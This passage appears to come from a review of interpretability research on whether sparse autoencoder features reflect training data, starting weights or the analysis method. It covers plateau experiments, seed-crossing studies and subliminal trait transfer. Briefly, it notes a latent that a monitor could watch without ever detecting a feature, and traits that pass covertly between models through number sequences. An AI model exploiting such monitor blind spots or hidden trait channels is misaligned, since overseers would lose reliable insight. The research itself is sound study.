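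Small dictionaries may also mix atomic features that often occur together. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, the researchers found one that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their SAE with 131,072 latents had a separate latent for each. On this account, a latent that seems to combine unrelated things is a sign that the dictionary is too small.

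### Testing the theory on different texts

The prediction most relevant to the text's influence is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text: the full collection, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the datasets not built from it, and the two halves of a random split of the datasets.

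They paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the latents matched, depending on the pair of collections. Latents that were common in both collections were more likely to match, as the theory predicts. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Few of these directions matched, and never more than 15 per cent.

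The comparison is meant to show that the overlap does not merely reflect similarity between the texts, but principal components are a weak baseline for this. When activations vary almost equally along two directions, a small change in the data can rotate the components by a large angle within the plane of those directions, so they can fail to match even for very similar texts. Some pairs of collections also shared texts, because the full collection contained the others.

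But the match rates probably understate the agreement between texts, because the same researchers' SAEs didn't match perfectly even when they differed only in random seed.

Embedding models are also a favourable case because developers train them so that similar texts produce similar output vectors, and users compare these vectors directly. A language model's residual stream instead holds intermediate results for later layers, along with by-products that nothing uses. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on residual streams next.

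### Where the assumptions may fail

Real SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, although the postulate allows no remainder. Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, for example, failed to explain 11 to 20 per cent of the variation, depending on the model and layer. The unexplained part could consist of rare atomic features, as the theory implies, or of structure that isn't sparse.

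The researcher must also choose K, and nobody knows the right value for a real model. In one test, a latent for words starting with "a" vanished as the dictionary grew and came back in the largest ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, it no longer vanished. The latent may therefore have vanished mainly because the limit on active latents was too strict, rather than because the dictionary grew.

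Some features never occur apart. Any text about jazz is also about music, which breaks the assumption that every combination occurs. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version of the recovery principle for such hierarchies, but it guarantees only when the latents are active. Suppose a text has music at strength 2 and jazz at strength 1, with directions a and b. Then

2a + 1b = 3a + 1(b − a)

and a dictionary with the directions a and b − a reproduces the activation just as well. In both dictionaries, one latent is active on all texts about music and the other only on texts about jazz. But someone who steers a model towards jazz needs to know whether to add b or b − a, and activations on ordinary text can't answer that.

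The recovery principle also assumes that training brings the SAE close to the lowest possible loss. This assumption can fail badly, as Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data show. With 3,200 latents for 3,200 features, T(m) is zero, and an SAE that came close enough to the lowest loss should find every feature, but their BatchTopK SAE found three. The artificial data do not fit the postulate exactly, because the number of active features varies between examples, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

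Even if all the assumptions hold, atomic features need not be features that the model uses. If text is a sparse mixture of features Dz, a random linear layer turns it into (WD)z, which also satisfies the postulate as long as the new directions remain distinct enough. The uniqueness theorem would then apply to an untrained network, and the atomic features would be the sparse features of its input. So the theory could explain why different searches find the same latents without showing that the latents come from anything the network learned. Researchers could find out how many of the shared latents come from training by repeating the comparison between texts on an embedding model with random weights.

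## Whether the network treats feature directions specially

Sparse structure can pass through an untrained network, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. One test is to disturb an activation and measure how much the later layers change. If features are working parts of the network, as the weights view holds, the later layers should respond differently to a disturbance along a feature's direction than to one along an arbitrary direction.

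### Why small disturbances should disappear

In superposition, each active feature adds a small false signal to the others. These signals do little harm if the network reads the features only once, but they can build up in a network that computes with the features at every layer, because each layer passes them to the next. Theorists have therefore argued that such a network must suppress weak signals and preserve strong ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) calls this feature-specific error correction.

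Suppose that a residual stream has 768 dimensions and 20,000 features, and that an inactive feature has no effect on the later layers until its value reaches 0.5. A disturbance along the feature's direction switches it on at a length of 0.5. A disturbance of length 1 in a random direction changes a typical feature by about 0.04 and raises the best-aligned of the 20,000 by about 0.14, so a random disturbance needs a length of about 3.5 to switch on any feature. An equal mixture of two feature directions needs a length of 0.71, because each feature receives only 1/√2 of that length.

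As a disturbance to an activation grows, the output should stay almost flat and then change sharply. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. The sharp change should occur at the smallest disturbance along feature directions. Researchers can run this test on any ordinary text, so they need only a direction to try, not texts about the feature.

### How the test works

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the activation a at the last token of a short web text, usually at layer 2. They rotate it towards a chosen direction without changing its length, so that only the direction of the disturbance matters:

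a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u

Here α is the angle of rotation, and u is the chosen direction minus its component along a, rescaled to length 1. For example, rotating (10, 0) by 30 degrees towards (0, 1) gives (8.7, 5), which still has length 10.

They put the rotated activation back into the model, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the residual stream at the second-to-last layer has moved. They use an early layer and a late one because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement. They increase α until the median change over 30 texts exceeds a threshold. A smaller angle needed to reach the threshold means that the model is more sensitive to the direction.

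The candidate feature directions include contrastive directions, which come from pairs of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", and the decoder directions of SAE latents. The researchers compare these with random directions, principal components, and random-difference directions, which are averages of the differences between the activations of randomly paired texts. A random-difference direction reflects the natural spread of the activations, as a contrastive direction does, but the paired texts have no concept in common.

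### Early results and a flawed baseline

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) reported the first of these experiments, on GPT-2 small. When Heimersheim rotated real activations in random directions, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The output showed no such plateau for artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

In a second experiment, he moved an activation towards the activation for an unrelated text. The difference between two real activations should involve only a few hundred features, so the disturbance should be more concentrated than a random one. The output changed sooner, as he had predicted.

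Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation x to another activation y is y − x, which contains −x, so part of the disturbance removed the original activation. When they instead used y − z, the difference between two other activations, directions from real and artificial activations had almost the same effect. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying he had become less confident in the second result. The plateaus don't depend on this comparison.

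Lee and Heimersheim also corrected the baseline for SAEs. Earlier studies had compared SAE directions with uniformly random directions, but activations vary much more along some directions than others, and GPT-2 is more sensitive to directions that follow this variation. All the SAE directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than uniformly random ones. Compared with random directions that follow the variation, some had more effect and others less, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents it kept active.

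Later experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B used differences between unrelated texts as random directions, which avoids both flaws. The contrastive directions came from 30 matched pairs of prompts for each concept. In all three models, rotating from English towards Mandarin ended the plateau at a much smaller angle than rotating in a random direction. Rotating from Python to Haskell and from male to female had the same effect in Gemma. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, even when researchers chose the latents most active on the text.

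Qwen's behaviour also changed along with the measurement. The model began to write differently at about the angle where the plateau ended. It wrote the most Mandarin at about 20 degrees, near the peak of the response, where about 80 per cent of its tokens were Mandarin.

### Features compared with their mixtures

A direction isn't a feature just because the model is highly sensitive along it. If the model is sensitive to the directions for wealth and gender, it may be just as sensitive to every direction between them, in which case neither of the two is special. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared pairs of directions with their mixtures.

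Suppose that a mixture of two directions ends the plateau. Let x be its size along the first direction, as a fraction of the size at which that direction alone would have ended the plateau, and let y be the same fraction for the second. (The size of a rotation by α is proportional to sin α.) The researchers tried several mixtures of each pair and found the exponent p for which the results best fit

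xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters once each direction has been scaled by its own sensitivity. With a very large p, each direction has a separate threshold, as in the example with 20,000 features. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, x and y are both 2^(−1/p), so the total size is √2 × 2^(−1/p):

| p | Size at which an equal mixture ends the plateau (single direction = 1) |
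|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| Unlimited | 1.41 |

An exponent of 2 can't single out the features. Suppose the response depends on 4a² + b², where a and b are the amounts of two features in the disturbance. A disturbance of length 1 along the second feature gives 1, while an equal mixture of length 1 gives 2.5, so the model is more sensitive to the mixture than to one of the features. If both weights were equal, every direction would give the same response. Superposition makes this worse because there are more features than dimensions, and a formula of this kind has only as many independent directions as there are dimensions.

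The next table shows results for layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. The MELBO method searches for the directions that most affect later layers, without using labelled prompts.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
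| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The contrastive directions covered 14 concepts such as sentiment and tense, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Their mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models, at other layers and with other measures of the response. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

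These results are consistent, but the effect is small. With p = 2.3, a mixture needs to be only about 5 per cent larger than a single direction to end the plateau, compared with 41 per cent if every feature had its own threshold. The researchers think the true value of p is higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. They tested this on an artificial network that removes noise from its input and represents 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. Its true feature directions gave p between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models.

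This check shows that p can detect error correction in a network that has it. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the artificial network didn't learn error correction by training on text. The researchers gave it random weights, fitted two scaling factors, and used an activation function that suppresses small values. They rely little on the exact numbers it produced.

### Why SAE directions look both random and special

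SAE directions ended the plateau no sooner than random ones in the experiments on three models, but their p was above 2 in the later study. The two results are compatible because p doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to each direction on its own. Suppose two SAE directions and a random direction each end the plateau at 40 degrees, and an equal mixture of the two SAE directions ends it at about 42 degrees. The model is then no more sensitive to either SAE direction than to the random one, yet the SAE directions have a p of about 2.3.

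The later study also chose its latents differently, using the 33 that were most active over 10,000 web texts in a single SAE on Gemma. These may be better aligned with the model's features than most of the dictionary, so the result doesn't extend to SAE latents in general. Lee and Heimersheim's experiments are another reason for caution, because the effects of SAE directions on GPT-2 varied with the SAE's type and sparsity.

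If the network corrects errors, feature directions should end the plateau sooner than both random directions and mixtures. Contrastive directions end it sooner than both, but SAE directions end it sooner only than mixtures. Perhaps many SAE directions point partly towards a feature and partly elsewhere, which would weaken both effects. Or perhaps the common latents are features and most of the others are not.

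End-to-end SAEs are trained with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, as well as, or instead of, the penalty for poor reconstruction. Even though this training takes the output into account, Lee and Heimersheim found that the resulting directions had no more effect on GPT-2 than those of ordinary SAEs. They suggest that end-to-end directions may be spread more evenly over the space, which would make them resemble uniformly random ones.

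### Basins around real activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also moved activations around circles without changing the activations' length, but measured how fast the output changes with the angle. The layers bring nearby activations closer together, relative to their surroundings, where the output changes slowly, and push them apart where it changes fast. The researchers call the regions of slow change attracting basins.

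Two real activations usually lay in separate basins on a circle through them, with a barrier of fast movement in between. Two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually shared one basin. The barrier was higher for a real pair than for an artificial pair in 94 to 98 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. The layers therefore respond to something in real activations that their mean and covariance don't capture.

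Finlayson and colleagues also found signs that the layers correct unusual activations. Real activations generally grow longer as they pass through the network, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers. Several layers later, the artificial activations began to grow almost as fast as real ones, which suggests the network had moved them into more ordinary regions.

Some basins corresponded to recognisable concepts. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin along the refusal direction, and those from helpful answers lay in another. Moving only the first token of the answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins, and the English one was the largest.

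The researchers used the basins to steer the model from English to Chinese. For each token, they chose the steering strength that would move the activation to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. Compared with the best fixed strength, this reduced the share of tokens in the wrong script on web text from 8.2 to 6.6 per cent and raised the share in Chinese from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent. The improvement is modest, but it shows that the basins' positions help predict what the model will write.

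This is weaker evidence that feature directions are special. Barriers separate most pairs of real activations, including pairs chosen at random, so we would expect a barrier between activations from English and Chinese text whether or not the model has a direction for language. The basins could surround whole activations instead of marking thresholds for individual features.

### Other explanations of the plateaus

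Plateaus might have nothing to do with superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that their first experiment may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations, which many theories would predict. Training could also make a network robust to small changes in general, without any mechanism that acts on separate features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reply that such general robustness would not by itself explain their main result, that p is higher for contrastive directions than for random differences.

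They consider another explanation more compatible with their results. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and when an activation leaves that surface, the layers may move it back. A contrastive direction might then end the plateau early because it leads along the surface to other real activations. This theory doesn't need a fixed list of feature directions, but it doesn't obviously explain the result for mixtures. Moving towards both poverty and femininity leads to activations like those of texts about poor women, and these activations are as real as the ones reached by moving towards only one of the two.

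Heimersheim wanted a way to recognise features without the dataset, and the response to a disturbance does come from the weights. But among the candidate directions, the contrastive ones come from prompts about concepts researchers chose beforehand, and the SAE latents come from the analysis data. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that their directions and activations come from data too. The test can therefore support or undermine a proposed feature, but can't reveal one that nobody has proposed. MELBO depends least on data about particular concepts, but the evidence for its directions is also the weakest, with an interval for p that starts at 2.01.

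The random-difference directions are some evidence that building a direction from real activations is not enough to make p high. They come from the same kind of data as contrastive directions and differ only in how the texts are paired, yet their p is close to 2. The data can suggest a direction, but the model's response still depends on whether that direction corresponds to a coherent concept.

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that a feature must have p above 2 but that other directions can too. This makes p useful for comparing groups of directions that researchers obtained in some other way, but unsuitable for defining a feature or for finding features without candidates.

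### Latents that match a feature but do not respond to it

Researchers can also switch a single latent on or off instead of disturbing the activation in many directions. For example, Bricken and colleagues raised the value of a latent for Arabic in their one-layer transformer, which made Arabic text more likely. Such successes may not be typical. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) studied models trained on artificial languages and found that most latents had no causal effect on the model's computation.

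Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested SAE latents on a small network whose true features are known. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.9. Bal then presented each feature on its own and checked whether its latent became active.

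The best SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching latents never responded to their features despite a similarity above 0.999. A deliberately poor SAE recovered 18, and three of those latents never responded.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of 77 per cent for a poor SAE from an earlier training run, in which 17 of 22 matched latents were inactive. But most of its matches were below the threshold of 0.9, and Bal mentions only one inactive latent above it. The later figures of 9 and 17 per cent are therefore a better guide to how often a close match fails.

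Opposite directions explain all five failures in the later run. The network stored some pairs of features as opposite directions on one line, and the SAE used a single latent for each line. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0), feature B along (−1, 0), and the latent along (1, 0). If we ignore the sign, the latent matches both features perfectly. But its encoder passes only positive values, so the latent is active for A and never for B. Setting the latent to a negative value by hand still makes the network output B. In Bal's tests, doing this changed the intended feature by 143 to 310 times as much as the others.

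These failures show that a latent's direction can match a feature even though its activation doesn't track that feature. A monitor watching this latent would never detect B, but someone could still use it to steer the network to produce B. The failures don't show that the features are unreal, because the network needs both A and B to reconstruct its input.

Bal also ran the test on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using contrastive directions for 83 concepts in place of known features. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the concept's direction, and one of those latents never responded to its concept. Seven latents are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

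Removing a latent can also make it seem less important than it is. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of chat models, points out that several latents may carry the same information, so the others can make up for the one that was removed. It therefore steers along each latent's direction instead. Steering avoids this problem but can make a latent seem more important than it is, since the model may respond to a direction that it doesn't normally use for the concept. The evidence that the model uses a latent is stronger if removing it and steering along it both have the expected effect.

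### Reading a feature's role from the weights

If the network treats a direction specially, its weights should show how. Liu and Deng (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026) look for this in the matrices that read and write the residual stream, without running any text through the model. They multiply a latent's encoder weights by the embedding table to see which input tokens would activate it, and its decoder direction by the unembedding to see which next tokens it would promote. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, the most promoted tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

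In this analysis, a latent counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B met these conditions on the output side. The share was higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents with a clear input token were common only in the early layers, and those with a clear output token were common only in the later layers.

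The exact share means little because it depends on the researchers' cut-offs. For Gemma-2-9B, it ranged from 50 per cent with lenient cut-offs to 10 per cent with strict ones. The pattern across layers was much more stable.

Liu and Deng then checked the predictions by removing latents while the model processed text. Removing a semantic latent typically changed the score of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing another latent of similar size, active at the same position, typically changed that score by at most 0.13. The results were similar for latents whose directions, according to the weights, should strongly affect the next layer's attention patterns. For these latents, the weights correctly predicted an effect on later computation.

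The method covers only direct connections. A latent in a middle layer may affect the output mainly through later feed-forward layers, in which case its direction may have no clear relation to any token or to the next layer's attention. Liu and Deng also normalise each latent's direction separately, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream. This difference hardly changed how they ranked the latents in the attention heads they checked. The latents still come from an SAE, so the choice of analysis data determines which directions the method can describe.

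In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method, WeightLens, to transcoders rather than SAEs. WeightLens finds the tokens whose embeddings align unusually well with a latent, and adds tokens from earlier latents that connect strongly to that latent. Some strong connections are only interference, like the weight from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer transformer. WeightLens therefore runs the model on each proposed token and keeps only those that activate the latent.

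In GPT-2 small, 58.8 per cent of latents received a description that passed this check, compared with 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. The method worked on latents that respond to particular tokens but failed on those that depend on context, which are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. For example, a list of tokens can't describe a latent that responds to "the" only when the word refers back to something already mentioned. Where WeightLens failed, descriptions based on the texts that activate a latent were also poor, so ignoring the data isn't the only cause of the difficulty.

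## Separating the training data from the starting weights by experiment

Disturbing the activations of a trained network can show whether it responds to a feature, but not whether the feature came from the training data or from the starting weights. To find that out, researchers have to train several networks, changing one cause at a time. Comparisons between seeds usually change the starting weights and the order of the data at the same time, while keeping the data the same.

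### Four kinds of pairs

A minimal design uses two sets of starting weights and two collections of text, such as web pages and scientific papers. Researchers train two models for each of the four combinations and show each model the text in a different random order. The eight models form 28 pairs. Four pairs share both starting weights and training data, eight share only the data, eight share only the starting weights, and eight share neither.

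The data order has to differ between the two runs in every pair. Runs with the same starting weights, data and order should ideally produce the same model, so their agreement would be trivial.

The researchers then run the same analysis data, drawn equally from both collections, through all eight models and train an SAE on each. If they analysed each model on its own training data, the latents could differ simply because the analysis texts did, as in Kissane and colleagues' experiment.

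Two latents match if their activations rise and fall together across the analysis data. Comparing their directions by cosine similarity would be misleading, because models with different starting weights have unrelated coordinates. Models with the same starting weights may still share some coordinates after training, which would raise the similarity regardless of what they had learned.

If features come from the training data, pairs of models that share data should match well whether or not they share starting weights. If features are accidents of a particular network, sharing data should help much less, and sharing starting weights might help more. The milder weights view, which is about what a model uses, is compatible with any match rates, but it implies that latents the models don't use should not count. If features are products of the search for them, changing the type of SAE should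 affect the match rates at least as much as changing the models.

The following match rates are invented to show how the comparison works:

| | Same training data | Different training data |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Different starting weights | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In this imaginary result, sharing the data adds 0.35 when the models also share starting weights (0.80 − 0.45) and 0.30 when they don't (0.70 − 0.40). Sharing the starting weights adds 0.10 when the models share data and 0.05 when they don't. Both matter, but the data matter several times as much.

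How much the data appears to matter also depends on which datasets are compared. Two samples of web pages contain nearly the same regularities, so swapping one for the other would change the features little even if they all came from the data. Swapping English prose for computer code would change them much more.

### What the controls add

The rate of 0.40 for models that share neither training data nor starting weights is hard to interpret without a pair of untrained networks for comparison. If two untrained networks with different random weights matched on 0.38 of their latents, almost all of the 0.40 could come from regularities in the analysis data that would show up in any network. If they matched on only 0.10, most of the 0.40 would reflect something both models learned, such as grammar common to both training collections.

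Pairs that share starting weights need a different baseline, because their untrained versions are identical. Researchers can compare each trained model with the network both started from. A latent that was already present in that network and survived both training runs would raise the match rate without either model having learned it.

A second control repeats the extraction on one model with a new SAE seed. If the two SAEs matched on 0.82 of their latents, the 0.80 for models that share both training data and starting weights would be about as high as the method allows. If they matched on 0.99 instead, the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 would be a real difference between the models, caused by the order of the data. The results of Paulo and Belrose suggest that the method's limit may be low with ordinary TopK SAEs.

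As a last, causal control, researchers remove each matched latent from both models, steer along its direction, and check whether the output probabilities change in the same way. They then recalculate the four rates using only the latents that pass. If the data's effect disappeared, it would have come from dataset features that neither model used.

### Models that differ only in seed

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of retrained language models. It adds nine new seeds to each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so most pairs of these models share their training data but not their starting weights.

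At the end of training, models with different seeds agreed moderately on multiple-choice questions. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' activations. The classifiers did about equally well on every seed. The models therefore contained similar information, but they could have represented it with different features.

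Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. Their loss jumped during training and their accuracy fell. A researcher who included one of them in a comparison could mistake the effects of a failed run for the ordinary effect of a new seed.

The suite includes six additional 160-million-parameter runs that were meant to separate the two causes. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, three vary only the order of the data and three vary only the starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked the saved weights and found that the second three runs do not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

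Three runs were supposed to have new starting weights, and at step 0 their weights did differ from the original model's. By step 1, exact copies of the original's weights had replaced them. To check that the finished models were trained from these copies, Tang and colleagues looked at rows of the embedding table that correspond to no token. Training changes these rows only through weight decay, which shrinks them without changing their direction. In all three finished models, the rows still pointed in the same direction as at step 1, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997.

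The three runs started slightly differently from the original, apparently because Adam's running averages of past gradients still contained a gradient from the discarded weights. By the end of training, the three models' weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on the data in a different order. A very small disturbance at the start can therefore greatly change the final weights, though not necessarily the features.

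This error affects any study that used the released runs to isolate the starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared the separated 160-million-parameter runs and suggested that the contributions of different kinds of text may be somewhat more sensitive to data order than to starting weights. The three faulty runs shared both their starting weights and their data order, so if the paper relied on them, we would expect its comparison of starting weights to show smaller differences.

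Tang and colleagues trained replacements, including models from two sets of starting weights, each trained separately on the Pile and on DCLM-baseline, another text collection. This is close to the two-by-two design, but some runs used a newer version of the training software, which lowers the learning rate on a different schedule. The combination of the new starting weights and the Pile exists only in the older version, so comparing all four combinations would mix the effect of the data with that of the software.

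They also retrained the original model with its own starting weights and data order, using the older software but different hardware. The retrained model behaved towards the original much like a model trained with a different data order, at least in their tests of how traits pass between models. Small numerical differences had accumulated over 143,000 steps, so even the seed does not fully determine a training run.

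### Crossing starting weights with data order

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used models small enough to train hundreds of times. The training data described relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but identified each city only by a number, without its coordinates. To predict this data well, a model had to build something like a map.

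The researchers trained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in seed, then trained each one further on a new task: giving the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test combined cities from both groups, which requires a single map of all the cities.

The models' original losses were within 5 per cent of each other, but their accuracy on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The order of the examples in the further training mattered much less than the original seed. Models with nearly equal losses had therefore learned representations that were not equally useful.

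A seed sets both a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. To separate the two effects, Yang and Park trained 100 models, one for each combination of ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other orders (the correlation was −0.12) or how well its order would do with other starting weights (0.02). The best of the ten seeds owed its success to its particular combination of weights and order, as its starting weights had an average score of only 0.15 with other orders.

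In the two-by-two design, if a set of starting weights helps with one order and hurts with another, the average effect of sharing it may be close to zero even though it matters in every run. Researchers would need to train several models in each cell and report how much the match rates vary. Yang and Park trained each combination only once, so some of the variation may also come from numerical accidents like those Tang and colleagues found.

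Another experiment showed that the difference lay in the representations. Yang and Park trained two poor models to bring their fifth-layer activations closer to a good model's, and the poor models' accuracy on the angle test rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they instead trained the poor models to copy the good model's output probabilities, the outputs became more alike, but accuracy stayed around 0.07. This agrees with Nielsen and colleagues' finding that models with close predictions can have different representations.

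Yang and Park could not identify which property of the representations made the scores differ, and simple measures of the representations' geometry barely predicted the scores. A good model might have features that a poor one lacks, or it might have the same features in a more convenient arrangement. Researchers would have to match features across the 100 models to distinguish these possibilities.

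### Removing part of the training data

The same researchers trained further models without any statements that related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Each model still saw all the cities and all the types of relation. It learned a separate map for each group of cities, but the data no longer determined how the two maps should fit together. In 30 tests, these models never exceeded an accuracy of 0.20 on the angle task, whereas 62 of the 278 ordinary models exceeded 0.205. The researchers set the 0.205 threshold just above the 30 scores, so the exact contrast partly reflects that choice, but the best ordinary models scored far higher.

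The missing statements were thus necessary for a shared map but not sufficient, since most ordinary models also failed to form one. Supplying the statements later did not help. When Yang and Park trained a finished model on relations between the groups, the two maps smeared together without merging, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold. Copying in activations from a model with a shared map did join them. The network could therefore represent a shared map, but the later training did not produce one.

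The circle of months in Karkada and colleagues' work remained after a similar deletion, probably because other words still connected the months indirectly. Here, however, no chain of statements connected a city in the Americas to one in Europe.

Neither experiment removed a topic from a language model's training data and then looked for the topic's features. Doing so would directly test Heimersheim's Wikipedia example. Researchers would train two models from the same starting weights, one on the full text and one on the text without a subject such as chess. They would then run the same chess articles through both models and train an SAE on each model's activations.

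If a latent for chess openings appeared only in the model that had learned about chess, the feature would depend on the training data. If it appeared in both models, the causal check would determine what kind of feature it was in each. If removing the latent damaged the chess-trained model's predictions about openings but left the other model's unchanged, it would be a model feature in the first and a dataset feature in the second.

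Choosing what to delete would be difficult. A filter for the word "chess" would miss lists of moves, while a very broad filter would also remove text about other games and competition in general. A fair comparison would need a third model, trained with an equal amount of unrelated text deleted instead, because removing any data may change features throughout the network.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

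The experiments nearest to a full two-by-two design measure a model's behavior rather than its features. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference, for example for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model on the sequences. The student also came to prefer owls when it started from the same base model as the teacher, but not when the two had different base models.

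Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for the case where the student and teacher start with the same weights. As *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) states it, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average, whatever the training text. In a small demonstration, a student learned to classify digits well above chance without seeing any digit labels.

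A simplified version shows why shared weights matter. Let the student have weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + Δ after a little training on the trait. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how fast each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

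ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays at the same distance, whatever x is about.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and Δ = (3, −1). The outputs differ by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student moves along (1, 2), whose dot product with Δ is positive (1). Given the same difference in output, a student with other starting weights and J = (−1, 2) would move along (−1, 2). The dot product of that step's direction with Δ is −5, so the step would not push the student in the direction of the trait.

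Rotating a network makes no difference to plain gradient descent, so a change of coordinates alone would not prevent the transfer. If the transfer fails, the models must differ in some other way, but not necessarily in their features. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) discusses one hypothesis, that raising the probability of one token unavoidably raises that of certain unrelated tokens. Such accidental links would resemble Olah and colleagues' interference weights, which also differ between seeds.

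### Exceptions to the need for shared weights

Tang and colleagues tested which properties a teacher and student must share for the transfer to occur. They trained teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on 10,000 number sequences from each teacher. Control students learned from numbers generated by a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median rise in probability among those students.

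| Teacher and student share | Above all controls | Median rise in these (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | |
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights and text, not order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Text and order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Text only | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | |
| Same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, not text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Text, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
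| Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred far more often than chance would explain in every condition, so it does not require shared starting weights. But among Pythia models trained on different orders of the Pile, sharing starting weights raised the proportion that transferred from 19 to 47 per cent. In OLMo, where the corpora differed, sharing starting weights made no difference, while sharing the training text raised the proportion from 37 to 48 per cent.

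The two families cover all four cells of the design only when combined. The OLMo comparison has no separately trained models with the same starting weights and text, and the Pythia comparison in the table has no second corpus. The percentages also depend on the range of training settings that Tang and colleagues tried. These percentages show that some transfer exists, but they do not estimate how much of their structure two models share.

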